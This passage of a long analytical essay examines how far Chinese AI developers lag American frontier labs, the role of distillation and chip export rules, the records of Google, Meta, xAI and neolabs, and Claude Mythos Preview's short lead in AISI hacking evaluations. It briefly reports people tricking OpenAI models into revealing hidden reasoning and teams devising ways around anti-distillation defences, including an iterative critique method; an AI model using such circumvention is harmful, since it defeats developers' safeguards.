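| January 2026 | Epoch AI, in Mint | Chinese models, average | 7 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek, in Hindustan Times | V4 Pro, DeepSeek's own tests | 3 to 6 months |
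| April 2026 | CAISI | V4 Pro, several kinds of task | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general index | 4 months |
| 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
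| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Straits Times | V4.1 Flash, LiveBench | Score 3 percent lower |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek insiders, in SBS | Forecast if distillation becomes impossible | 9 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether developers could see the test questions. Questions from a public test may end up in a model's training data, or a developer may train on very similar ones. *How far behind are open models* found that the lag was almost twice as long on tests whose questions are private. It suggests the lag is probably longer still in real work, because the big closed developers have more paying customers to learn from. But it also gives reasons why private tests could exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and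 a badly configured host makes a model look worse than it is. OpenAI also had access to part of one of the private tests.

AISI also found a wider gap on a long task than on short ones. On 70 short hacking exercises, GLM-5.2 was about as good as the best American models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short exercises, but on the long attack it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier. Small differences in reliability would produce this pattern if they compound over many steps, as in the model of long tasks described earlier, but AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

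A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in scores. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026. An American model had first reached that score 3.4 months earlier, but by June the best American model had reached 60. Epoch AI put the gap in May at four months, or 8 points on its own scale, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two models OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The four-month figure is uncertain because individual scores have wide margins of error. Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's April model, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's scale, with a range from 148 to 159 that includes GPT-5.5's score.

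Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 percent gap is a difference in test scores and can't be converted into a lag in months. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, so DeepSeek's model missed about 14 percent more points. Near the top of a test, a big improvement can add only a few points. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese, and the analyst, Robert Lea, warned that such rankings change.

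According to SBS, people at DeepSeek think their company is now three to six months behind. They forecast that the gap would grow to nine months if nobody could distil American models any more, which hasn't happened. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports the nine-month figure alongside the new chip rules, so readers could easily mistake it for a measurement of the combined effect of those rules and losing distillation.

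The best way to judge whether the gap has closed is to compare results from the same method over time. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was smallest when R1 came out and has grown since, on both private and public tests. On Epoch AI's index, it grew slightly, from three months to four. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability shrank, from between 6 and 10 months for models released up to September 2025 to between 4 and 7 months in mid-2026. But AISI warned that this doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence found the fastest convergence, from 15 percent early in 2026 to 9 percent in May and 3 percent in September. In November, Tom's Hardware reported Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Anthropic's newest model and 47 for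 Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. That 18-point gap can't be compared with June's, which was half as large, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between.

These results suggest that the gap varies with each release but has no clear long-term trend towards zero. The Chinese developers improved about as fast as the leaders, which keeps the lag constant in the worked example.

### How they kept up

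Chinese developers kept pace with better-funded rivals for two years with the help of their own methods, the outputs of American models, and chips they rented or imported.

Chinese developers' methods partly explain how close their models have come. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute for a model that scored slightly higher on the index, at 150.0 against 148.2. If methods everywhere become three times as efficient each year, the time between the releases accounts for a factor of about 1.7, leaving a factor of 6 or 7. Moonshot's own insights may explain part of the rest, but so may distillation. Epoch AI also labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and K2.5's score may be too high because the index includes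 public tests.

Moonshot told China's National Business Daily in July that K3's improvements came from original changes to the architecture, and denied that they came from distillation. Z.ai says that a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, perform as well as models three or four times its size. Neither claim has much independent support so far. If the claims are true, American developers can adopt the ideas as soon as they learn of them, as they could with the ideas in V3.

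The evidence for distillation comes mostly from the companies that object to it. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among those responsible. That is about 250 times the number of answers DeepSeek used to train its small R1 models. OpenAI traced a campaign to people associated with Moonshot, who had tricked its models into revealing reasoning that is normally hidden. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that the campaign began on 1 July, peaked at 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July, and involved more than 15,000 user accounts before OpenAI shut it down on 28 July.

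Those dates fit Moonshot's denial fairly well. Moonshot released K3 in July, so a campaign that began on 1 July could have had little influence on it, though the company might have collected data earlier or from other companies. The same article relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that both DeepSeek and Moonshot later made extensive use of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, to train their own models. Overall, distillation probably helped, but nobody outside these companies can tell how much.

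The worked example left out distillation, which changes who benefits from an insight. A developer that copies a leader's answers gets some of the benefit of the leader's compute without buying any chips or understanding how the leader produced those answers. Like using a released or stolen model, this shortens the developer's lag but doesn't help it take the lead. It also works only for abilities that the leader sells. That might be one reason for K3's poor result on ExploitBench, and The Decoder's headline suggests distillation as a possible explanation.

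Access to advanced chips also helped Chinese companies. According to SBS, they got Nvidia's best chips by smuggling them or by renting machines in other countries. Moonshot rents the compute it trains on and prefers foreign providers. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), consultant Paul Triolo says that Alibaba also relies heavily on data centres abroad, while other developers mix Nvidia and Chinese chips. Chinese companies still had much less to spend than their rivals. Mint cites estimates that the largest cloud companies, mostly American, spent about $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, while China's internet leaders spent $57 billion.

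Some analysts doubted that chips were holding back training. In the January 2026 Barron's article that Mint carried, Kyle Miller of Georgetown University said he didn't think limited compute would stop Chinese companies from making models near the frontier. He expected the shortage to show when they tried to serve large numbers of customers. Z.ai had just cut sales of its programming service to a fifth of their previous level because its servers were overloaded. But training models and serving customers require the same chips, so a shortage for one can easily become a shortage for the other.

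### The restrictions of late 2026

In autumn 2026, American companies and the US government began to withdraw two of these kinds of help. If Chinese developers depended mainly on their own insights, they should have been able to carry on much as before.

OpenAI and Anthropic began tightening their defences against distillation in September. Chinese developers say American models now give shallower answers to suspicious questions, or pass them to a weaker model. A researcher at one Chinese company thinks the newest models also use slightly unusual words, which leave a statistical fingerprint on any model trained on their answers. SBS reports that Chinese companies have special teams that look for ways around these defences. One method is to have an American and a Chinese model answer the same question, ask the American model to criticise the Chinese model's answer and suggest corrections,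 and repeat. Even so, employees say copying the full reasoning of the best American models has become almost impossible.

Anthropic claims that its defences cut the data collected through suspected distillation by 90 to 99 percent. That figure can only include attempts Anthropic noticed, and developers can also switch to distilling another company's models. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters, in the report carried by The Business Times, that the company had started to distil Google's and Meta's models instead.

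The government's rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November. The Commerce Department had previously advised that export controls did not cover selling computing time, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under the new rule, anyone who uses advanced American chips to give a Chinese company large amounts of computing power needs a licence, wherever the data centre is. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that a developer can't avoid it by spreading the work over several linked data centres.

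Figures from DeepSeek's models give an idea of what a developer can still do below that limit. On 750 chips of similar speed, R1's reasoning stage would take about eight days, V3's main training run about five months, and a run the size of Kimi K2.5's, at the same efficiency, about eight and a half months. So the rule barely affects a project like R1, which adds a new idea to a model the developer already has, but it makes training a large new model from scratch very slow.

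Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made a similar distinction when he spoke to VOA. He expected the defences against distillation to take effect sooner than limits on rented chips, because developers use other models' answers mostly in the later stages of training, when they update existing models. The chip limits would mainly affect the long early stage of training that a new flagship model needs.

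The early reports fit this. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed the defences against distillation, and expected the chip rule to delay the model until early 2027 or later. The rule can hardly have caused the original delay, because it was a week old when the report appeared and existing providers had 90 days to get a licence. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4 the same week, but built it on an existing model.

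Moonshot seems to depend more on rented chips. The Business Times reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take twelve or more if it loses all foreign computing power. Its next model, K4, might not appear until mid-2027. A company that releases a model every six months falls six months further behind the frontier before each new release, or three months on average. A year between models doubles these figures, so Moonshot's average lag would grow by three months even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before.

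DeepSeek's internal forecast can also be used to estimate roughly how much distillation helps. If losing distillation would increase the lag from between three and six months to nine, then distillation shortens the lag by three to six months. At the growth rate in the worked example, that corresponds to two to four times as much effective compute, much less than the twentyfold gap in compute that Liang reportedly described between DeepSeek and the American leaders. If the forecast is about right, DeepSeek's own methods, its use of published ideas and its existing chips explain more of its position than distillation does.

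These reports are only a partial test. The two restrictions arrived within three months of each other, and most of the evidence consists of predictions from anonymous insiders, who may be pessimistic or preparing excuses. Large new models also run late for ordinary reasons. Z.ai and Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' questions about the delays. Providers that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and the government will decide case by case, so the chip rule has not yet had its full effect. Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for machines in Europe.

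Chinese developers can also turn to Chinese chips. Alibaba's chief executive said in November that Chinese chips would support all of the company's training, and the developer MiniMax told its staff that it would adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster. DeepSeek and Z.ai have been working with Huawei on training systems. But according to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin can perform 35 to 50 quadrillion. Huawei's manufacturer also can't buy the best production equipment, so China can't easily make up the difference by making more chips.

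Triolo called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term, though he thinks the change could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Until they have enough chips of their own, even developers with excellent methods will need Washington's permission to rent the machines that get the most out of those methods.

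## Google, Meta and xAI: ample resources without the lead

Unlike Chinese developers, which had good methods but too few chips, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI have had plenty of chips. Yet each has spent long periods behind smaller or younger rivals. Google's case looks like the strongest evidence against the complementarity argument, because Google had ample resources and its researchers invented the transformer, but OpenAI used it to build the leading language models.

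### From the transformer to GPT-3

Inventing the transformer took little compute. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes training the first transformers to translate between languages on one machine with eight Nvidia chips. The smaller version trained in 12 hours and scored 27.3 on English to German by BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. The best earlier system had scored 26.4 and used about 23 times as much compute as the smaller version. The larger version took three and a half days, or 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, and scored 28.4.

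The training text came from a standard public collection. The team tested many variants, so the whole project took more than those few days, but a well-equipped university could probably have done it. Yudkowsky was right that a small group with modest hardware can find an idea that changes the field.

Google published the design, and for a while Google and OpenAI used it on a similar scale. The basic version of BERT, Google's 2018 model for analysing text, had 110 million parameters and took four days to train on 16 of Google's own chips, according to *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). OpenAI's GPT-1, from June 2018, had 117 million parameters.

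OpenAI then increased the size of its models from 1.5 billion parameters in GPT-2 (February 2019) to 175 billion in GPT-3 (May 2020) without fundamentally changing the architecture (*Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis*, 2021). The largest model in Google's T5 family had 11 billion parameters (*Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023).

GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula, about 14,000 times that of the larger transformer. At the speed it reached in 2017, Google's eight-chip machine would have needed about 130 years to train GPT-3.

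OpenAI's own insight was that training much larger models would be worthwhile. For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), it trained models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, partly to test whether performance would keep improving smoothly with size. The amount of text also had to grow, from 40 gigabytes for GPT-2 to 570 for GPT-3. One participant in the discussions behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) compared the work to a particle accelerator experiment, because it needed separate teams to run the machines, develop the algorithms and look for faults in the model.

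Microsoft supplied the money and computing power OpenAI lacked. In July 2019 it agreed to invest $1 billion, and by May 2020 it had built OpenAI a cluster with 10,000 graphics chips. GPT-3's final training run cost only a few million dollars, so the investment probably mattered more for experiments and for the larger models that followed. By October 2025 Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth some $135 billion. It took a good share of the profit, as Teece would expect of the owner of a scarce complementary asset.

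### Why Google moved more slowly

Google had ample compute. By April 2022 it had trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, on 6,144 of its own chips, a number listed in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022). But Google had no public rival to ChatGPT when OpenAI released it that November.

Google's leaders attributed this to caution. At a staff meeting in December 2022, chief executive Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean, then the head of AI research, said Google had to move more conservatively than a small company because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, left Google in 2021 after it wouldn't release a chatbot he had helped build. He later complained that big companies worry too much about their brands to launch anything fun.

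Caution about products doesn't explain why Google hadn't trained something like GPT-3 by 2020, since it could have kept the model private. In a 2024 interview, David Luan, who worked on language models at OpenAI and then at Google, pointed to how Google allocated its chips. Its main AI lab divided them among researchers using credits, so anyone who wanted to do one enormous training run had to persuade many colleagues to give up their share. OpenAI could put much of its compute into a single project.

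All of these people had reasons to prefer their own version. Luan's matters most for the complementarity argument, because it suggests that we shouldn't compare total stocks of compute. In the worked example, the incumbent had 20 units of compute and the challenger had 1. If the incumbent's managers will commit only half a unit to a new idea, the challenger can commit twice as much. The complementarity argument assumes that incumbents will use their large stocks of compute to exploit a leaked insight. Here the insight was public, but Google's group published no conventional language model larger than GPT-3 until December 2021, when its other AI laboratory, DeepMind, described the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. DeepMind had trained Gopher some time earlier, so the group was quicker to apply the idea than its publications suggested.

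Google eventually used its advantages. In 2023 it merged its two AI laboratories, and in 2024 it reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a deal that brought Shazeer back. In August 2024, about 20 months after ChatGPT's release, Google overtook OpenAI on a prominent ranking for the first time, when an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro reached the top of LMArena, a website where people vote on anonymous answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached the top in March 2025. Gemini 3 had the best scores on many tests in November 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by declaring an internal emergency. Google could catch up despite the delay because it still had its own chips, its advertising income and a huge stock of data.

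Google has not stayed clearly ahead. In *AI #195*, from November 2026, the commentator Zvi recommended Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for the hardest tasks and put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra close behind it on general indexes. He mentioned Google's newest models, Hydrogen and Neon, only briefly.

OpenAI's long lead in 2020 was far from decisive in Bostrom's sense, mainly because GPT-3 could do so little. A rival's hesitation would be much more dangerous if the leading system could do most AI research.

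### Borrowing what the challenger lacks

OpenAI's success suggests one reply to the complementarity argument, which is that a challenger without compute, data and engineering can raise the money to get them. Anthropic is an even better example. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 and raised $124 million in their first round. It later got billions of dollars, and much of its compute, from Amazon and Google. By September 2026 its Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of both backers' models.

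So today's incumbents don't always win. Two of the world's strongest developers were recently challengers that used other companies' machines. But both took years to reach the frontier, and they had well-equipped rivals when they got there.

Investors have since tried to repeat these successes with "neolabs", start-ups that do research first and products later. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports that The Economist counted 29 of them founded over two years, with $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35 percent had released anything commercial. The investment firm Leonis Capital used a wider definition and counted $94.3 billion for 119 laboratories since 2024, in a report that Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026) carries in Chinese. Both counts average about $790 million per laboratory.

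Of these laboratories, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever started in June 2024, relies most heavily on finding a new idea. He thinks AI has moved from an age of scaling, when developers could rely on more data and chips, to an age of research, when progress depends on new ideas. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has built models more conventionally. The table also includes three laboratories with other research programmes. The figures for AMI Labs and Flapping Airplanes come from Ámbito's *Neolabs*, and those for Discovery Loop, which Dean founded after leaving Google, come from Inc. Russia.

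| Laboratory | Research idea | Money raised | Reported results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Superintelligence | Neglected aspects of how the brain works | $7 billion to $8 billion | No product or public demonstration by July 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | AI that customers can adapt themselves | $2 billion in its first large round | A customisation service, and the open-weight model Inkling |
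| AMI Labs | Models that understand the physical world | About $1 billion | Still researching new architectures |
| Flapping Airplanes | Training with less data and compute | About $1.2 billion | No product |
| Discovery Loop | AI agents that run research experiments | $1.2 billion | No product; says its agents have completed 5,000 cycles of improvement |

Inkling, released in July 2026, is the best evidence of what the money can buy. It has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion for each token, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). Thinking Machines trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, sound and video. The usual formula for training compute, which is rough for such a mixture, gives 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times as much as DeepSeek-V3 and about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Thinking Machines, a company of about 200 people, completed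 this very large training run and released the model within 17 months of announcing itself in February 2025.

Thinking Machines did not take the lead with Inkling, which it calls "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", as quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*. Its researchers also used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early data for the later stages of training, and two co-founders had left for OpenAI in January. Investors don't seem to mind, as The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reports talks to raise at least $1 billion more at a valuation of $40 billion or higher, though it relies on a single unnamed source.

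### What investors are paying for

Most neolabs are too young to judge. The companies in the table are between a few months and a little over two years old, while OpenAI took more than four years from its founding to produce GPT-3. Their lack of products is weak evidence against their ideas, especially for SSI, which never planned to sell anything early. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* raised the possibility that a first product was close.

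Leonis Capital found that investors often priced neolabs as if they were bidding at an auction for researchers leaving big companies. They looked at who the founders were, who would join them and how eager other investors seemed, and one popular round became a reason for a higher price in the next. Discovery Loop, which has 43 employees, raised $28 million per employee.

These sums mostly show that famous researchers can raise money, sometimes before they have an idea that anyone can check. They are weaker evidence for the objection's premise that good ideas attract money. An unknown team could find it much harder to raise a billion dollars without demonstrating its idea, and a demonstration would also alert its rivals.

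SSI tried to avoid this by showing its work to very few people. Before investing in July 2026, Nvidia obtained what the announcement called rare access to the research, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). But Nvidia sells chips to nearly all of SSI's rivals. It has good commercial reasons to keep the research secret, and it may do so. Even then, other developers can already infer from its investment that SSI has something worth scaling.

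Incumbents also own parts of these challengers. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has invested in SSI and Discovery Loop, and its venture fund GV has invested in Flapping Airplanes. If one of these startups makes a great discovery, Google will profit from it and may hear about it early.

### How long it takes to get the compute

A challenger with money still needs time to build a computing cluster. About ten months passed between Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and the announcement of a finished cluster. xAI was faster, taking 122 days by its own account to set up Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in an existing factory building in Memphis. That is close to the minimum for a project of this size, and Musk had billions of dollars and a building ready.

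Renting machines can be quicker, but often nobody has any to spare. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues in *Compute is a Strategic Resource* that demand for the best chips far exceeds supply, and notes that Nvidia's top chip costs three times as much as its equivalent did five years earlier, after inflation. Compute is also by far the largest expense for AI companies. OpenAI spends almost ten times as much on it as on salaries, so a start-up with enough money to hire excellent researchers may have only a small fraction of what it needs to test their ideas at full scale.

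SSI depended mainly on Google's chips until the Nvidia deal, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. The new agreement should multiply its compute by ten within 12 months, according to Dina (2026), *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. But in the worked example the incumbent multiplies its compute by five in the same year, so a challenger growing tenfold from a twentieth of the incumbent's compute ends the year at a tenth. Its lag falls from 13 months to about 10. If it also had a private insight worth ten times the compute, it would roughly catch up by the end of that year, provided that nobody had copied the insight.

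Money does weaken the complementarity argument, because a well-funded challenger can get large amounts of compute within four to twelve months. Google took longer than that to overtake OpenAI after ChatGPT came out. A challenger with a very large insight, rich backers and slow rivals could therefore lead for a year or more. By then it would be a heavily funded company with powerful shareholders, very different from the basement project Yudkowsky described.

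### Meta after Llama

Meta did try to use a good idea quickly. DeepSeek published V3's methods in December 2024, and according to news reports the following month, Meta had assigned groups of engineers to study them. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was the first Llama to use mixture of experts, as V3 did, although Meta must have started work on it before V3 appeared.

Meta's Llama 4 was a disappointment. Meta advertised a high ranking on LMArena, but it had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the model people could download ranked far lower. Meta never released Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. It spent about $72 billion on capital investment in the year Llama 4 came out, mostly on data centres and servers. That is about nine times what SSI has raised in total, though not all of it was available to Meta's AI researchers, because Meta also needs machines for advertising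 and social media.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by recruiting researchers. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which supplies labelled training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to run a new AI laboratory. It also offered leading researchers very high pay. Meta already had the chips, so Zuckerberg evidently thought it was short of talent. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, a year after Llama 4. When Anthropic's Claude took first place on the Artificial Analysis index that September, no Muse model was close enough to be its main competitor.

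Premise 5 of the complementarity argument, that incumbents apply a leaked insight to their larger stocks of compute and data, therefore needs a qualification. A developer that has read a technical report still needs engineers who can make the method work with its own data and machines. Meta had the money to hire them and still lost about a year. Other incumbents were not delayed in the same way, so a challenger still faces competition when one incumbent fails.

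### xAI and the largest clusters

xAI began with neither a famous algorithm nor a stock of chips. Musk announced the company in July 2023, raised about $12 billion the following year, and had doubled Colossus to about 200,000 chips by early 2025. That was ten times as many as DeepSeek reportedly had in mid-2026. xAI has since built a second cluster, Colossus 2.

xAI briefly took the lead in July 2025, when Grok 4 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index only two years after the company's launch. xAI had used far more compute than before on reinforcement learning, which OpenAI and DeepSeek had already shown to be useful. With its enormous resources, it applied the method on a larger scale and overtook the companies that had developed it, much as complementarity predicts. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed Grok 4 about a month later.

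By September 2026 xAI had fallen well behind. Its Grok 4.7 scored 46 on the index, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Xiaomi, a Chinese company better known for phones and cars, reported 46.3 for its open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

Artificial Analysis revised the index that month, so the three scores may not all come from the same version. The near tie between Grok and Xiaomi's model is weak evidence for that reason, and because Xiaomi published its own score. The gap between Grok and Claude is more reliable. The best score on the index fell from 60 in June to 58 in September even though the models had improved, so the newer tests seem to be harder. If Grok's 46 came from the older, easier version, its real deficit would be more than 12 points.

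### Chips without the lead

A developer with plenty of chips can still fall behind if its methods are weak. One with four times as many chips as its rival but a fifth of the efficiency has 80 percent of the rival's effective compute. Differences of that size are common. Mertens and colleagues found that training compute explained 45 percent of the variation in scores among models from ten major developers. Data, methods, engineering and chance account for the rest.

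Total capacity is also a poor measure of how much compute goes into a model. A company with a large cluster can use much of it on failed runs or on running a popular chatbot, and outsiders seldom know the proportions. We therefore can't infer from the records of Meta and xAI how much more efficient their rivals' methods are.

The cases of Google, Meta and xAI do count against the simplest alternative to complementarity, that whoever has the most compute leads. But no general-purpose language model has reached the frontier without a very large amount of compute. OpenAI and Anthropic both had to get theirs from richer companies, and a new challenger would have to do the same. However, a company like Meta, with spare chips and mediocre methods, would gain a great deal from learning the challenger's idea, and it could afford to hire the people who had it.

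## Claude Mythos Preview and the length of a leader's lead

An incumbent that finds an insight first can use it in its next training run, without the delay that a challenger faces. In the worked example, a private tenfold insight lengthened the incumbent's lead over the challenger from 13 months to 23. So complementarity limits what challengers can do with an insight and lengthens the lead of a developer who is already ahead. Only other incumbents are well placed to close that lead quickly.

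The best recent test is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. According to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Anthropic claimed the model was too powerful for general release. The company let selected partners use it to find and fix software flaws through a programme called Project Glasswing.

### A lead of about two weeks

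AISI tried Mythos Preview on the 32-step simulated attack on a company network described earlier. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, averaged 16.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 had also finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. By then AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished it in 6 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, involving industrial control systems, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

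On this evidence, Anthropic led for about two weeks, lost the lead, and regained it by the middle of May. But ten attempts are too few to be precise. Two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the gap between 6 and 3 might be luck, and the models that tied in April might not be equally good. The second simulation makes a real lead in May more likely. AISI's shorter exercises don't help show which model is better, because they have become too easy. Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI lifted a limit on how much text it could generate.

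OpenAI can't have matched Mythos Preview by copying it. Sixteen days is too short to learn of a method and train a frontier model with it, so OpenAI must have already been developing GPT-5.5. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3's main training run alone took almost two months. This is consistent with the complementarity argument, in which incumbents can get an insight through leaks or find it independently. Developers with less compute took longer. Epoch AI puts the average lag for open-weight models at four months, about eight times OpenAI's delay.

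The lead was far from decisive even while it lasted. AISI gave the models initial access to the network, which had no defenders, and didn't penalize them for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

### Insight, compute or both

The public record doesn't show what made Mythos Preview so capable. Epoch AI's table of models includes an early version of it, but gives neither its training compute nor a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its capabilities could have come from a better method, a larger training run or both.

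In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend, only weeks apart. If one company had found a great secret, only its model should have exceeded the trend. The timing fits better with something both companies had, such as larger clusters or ideas that were already circulating.

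The growth rate in the worked example also suggests that neither company was far ahead. If only Anthropic had an insight that multiplied effective compute tenfold, it would have been about 10 months ahead of an equally well-equipped rival. A lead of 16 days corresponds to about 1.13 times as much effective compute. Either Anthropic had no insight of that size, or OpenAI had an advantage of its own that nearly made up for it. This reasoning assumes that progress in hacking keeps pace with effective compute, which one test can't establish.

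The improvement between April and May is just as hard to explain, because Anthropic may have trained the model for longer, used better data or changed its methods. Both results came from versions of Mythos Preview, so AISI concludes that capabilities can jump without a new model release.

Compute also helps a leader after training. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. A company that can afford more tokens will get further with the same model.

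### How often the lead changes hands

Epoch AI has measured leads more broadly by recording which model had the highest score on its index at each date. GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models, including Claude 3 Opus, led between then and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

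At the worked example's rate of growth, effective compute increases by a factor of about 1.4 in seven weeks. That is within the range Amodei gave for ordinary improvements in methods. No lead on record since GPT-4 has been long enough to suggest that one company had a tenfold insight to itself for long.

Some of these changes of leader may not have been real. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-week lead amounts to about two points. The margins of error are much wider. GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader in June 2026, scored 161.3, with a range from 158 to 170, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and acknowledges that some leads would last moderately longer if it counted only clear differences.

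Companies also lead for longer than their models do, because a company's new model often replaces its own previous one in the lead. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in 2024 before OpenAI's o1 overtook it, so the company led for 194 days in total. It led again from April to November 2025 with four successive models (o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro), until Google released Gemini 3 Pro. A developer can therefore stay slightly ahead for half a year, even though each of its models leads for less time.

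### Leads that outsiders can't see

Epoch AI's count starts when a company releases a model, but the company can use it before then. Suppose one developer finishes a model in January and announces it in April. Another finishes an equally good model in March and releases it two weeks after the first is announced. The public sees a two-week lead, but the first developer was two months ahead and could have spent that time using the model for its own research.

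Companies can also keep a model out of public rankings by not releasing it. Mythos Preview has no score on the index, so it isn't among the 17 leaders, although it was probably the best model in the world at hacking for part of that spring. But private leads aren't always longer than public ones, because rivals have unreleased models too. If every company waits equally long before a release, the private and public leads are the same length.

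Project Glasswing shows what a private lead can be used for. Anthropic's partners were already using Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before the company announced it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Other strong models were available by June, so not all of the increase can be attributed to Mythos Preview. Still, an attacker with a private lead of the same length could have found many of those flaws and used them before anyone else knew they existed.

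### Using AI to do the research

A leader might turn a short lead into a lasting one by having its AI do the research for the next model. If each model speeds up the research, progress could keep accelerating without any new chips. Davidson and others call this a software intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's foom was an early version of the idea.

The main objection is that research labor and compute are also complements. AI researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and experiments take compute. If a company had a million tireless AI researchers but the same chips as before, most of them might be waiting for results.

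Davidson sets out a precise version of the objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, using a formula that economists call a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on the two inputs it is

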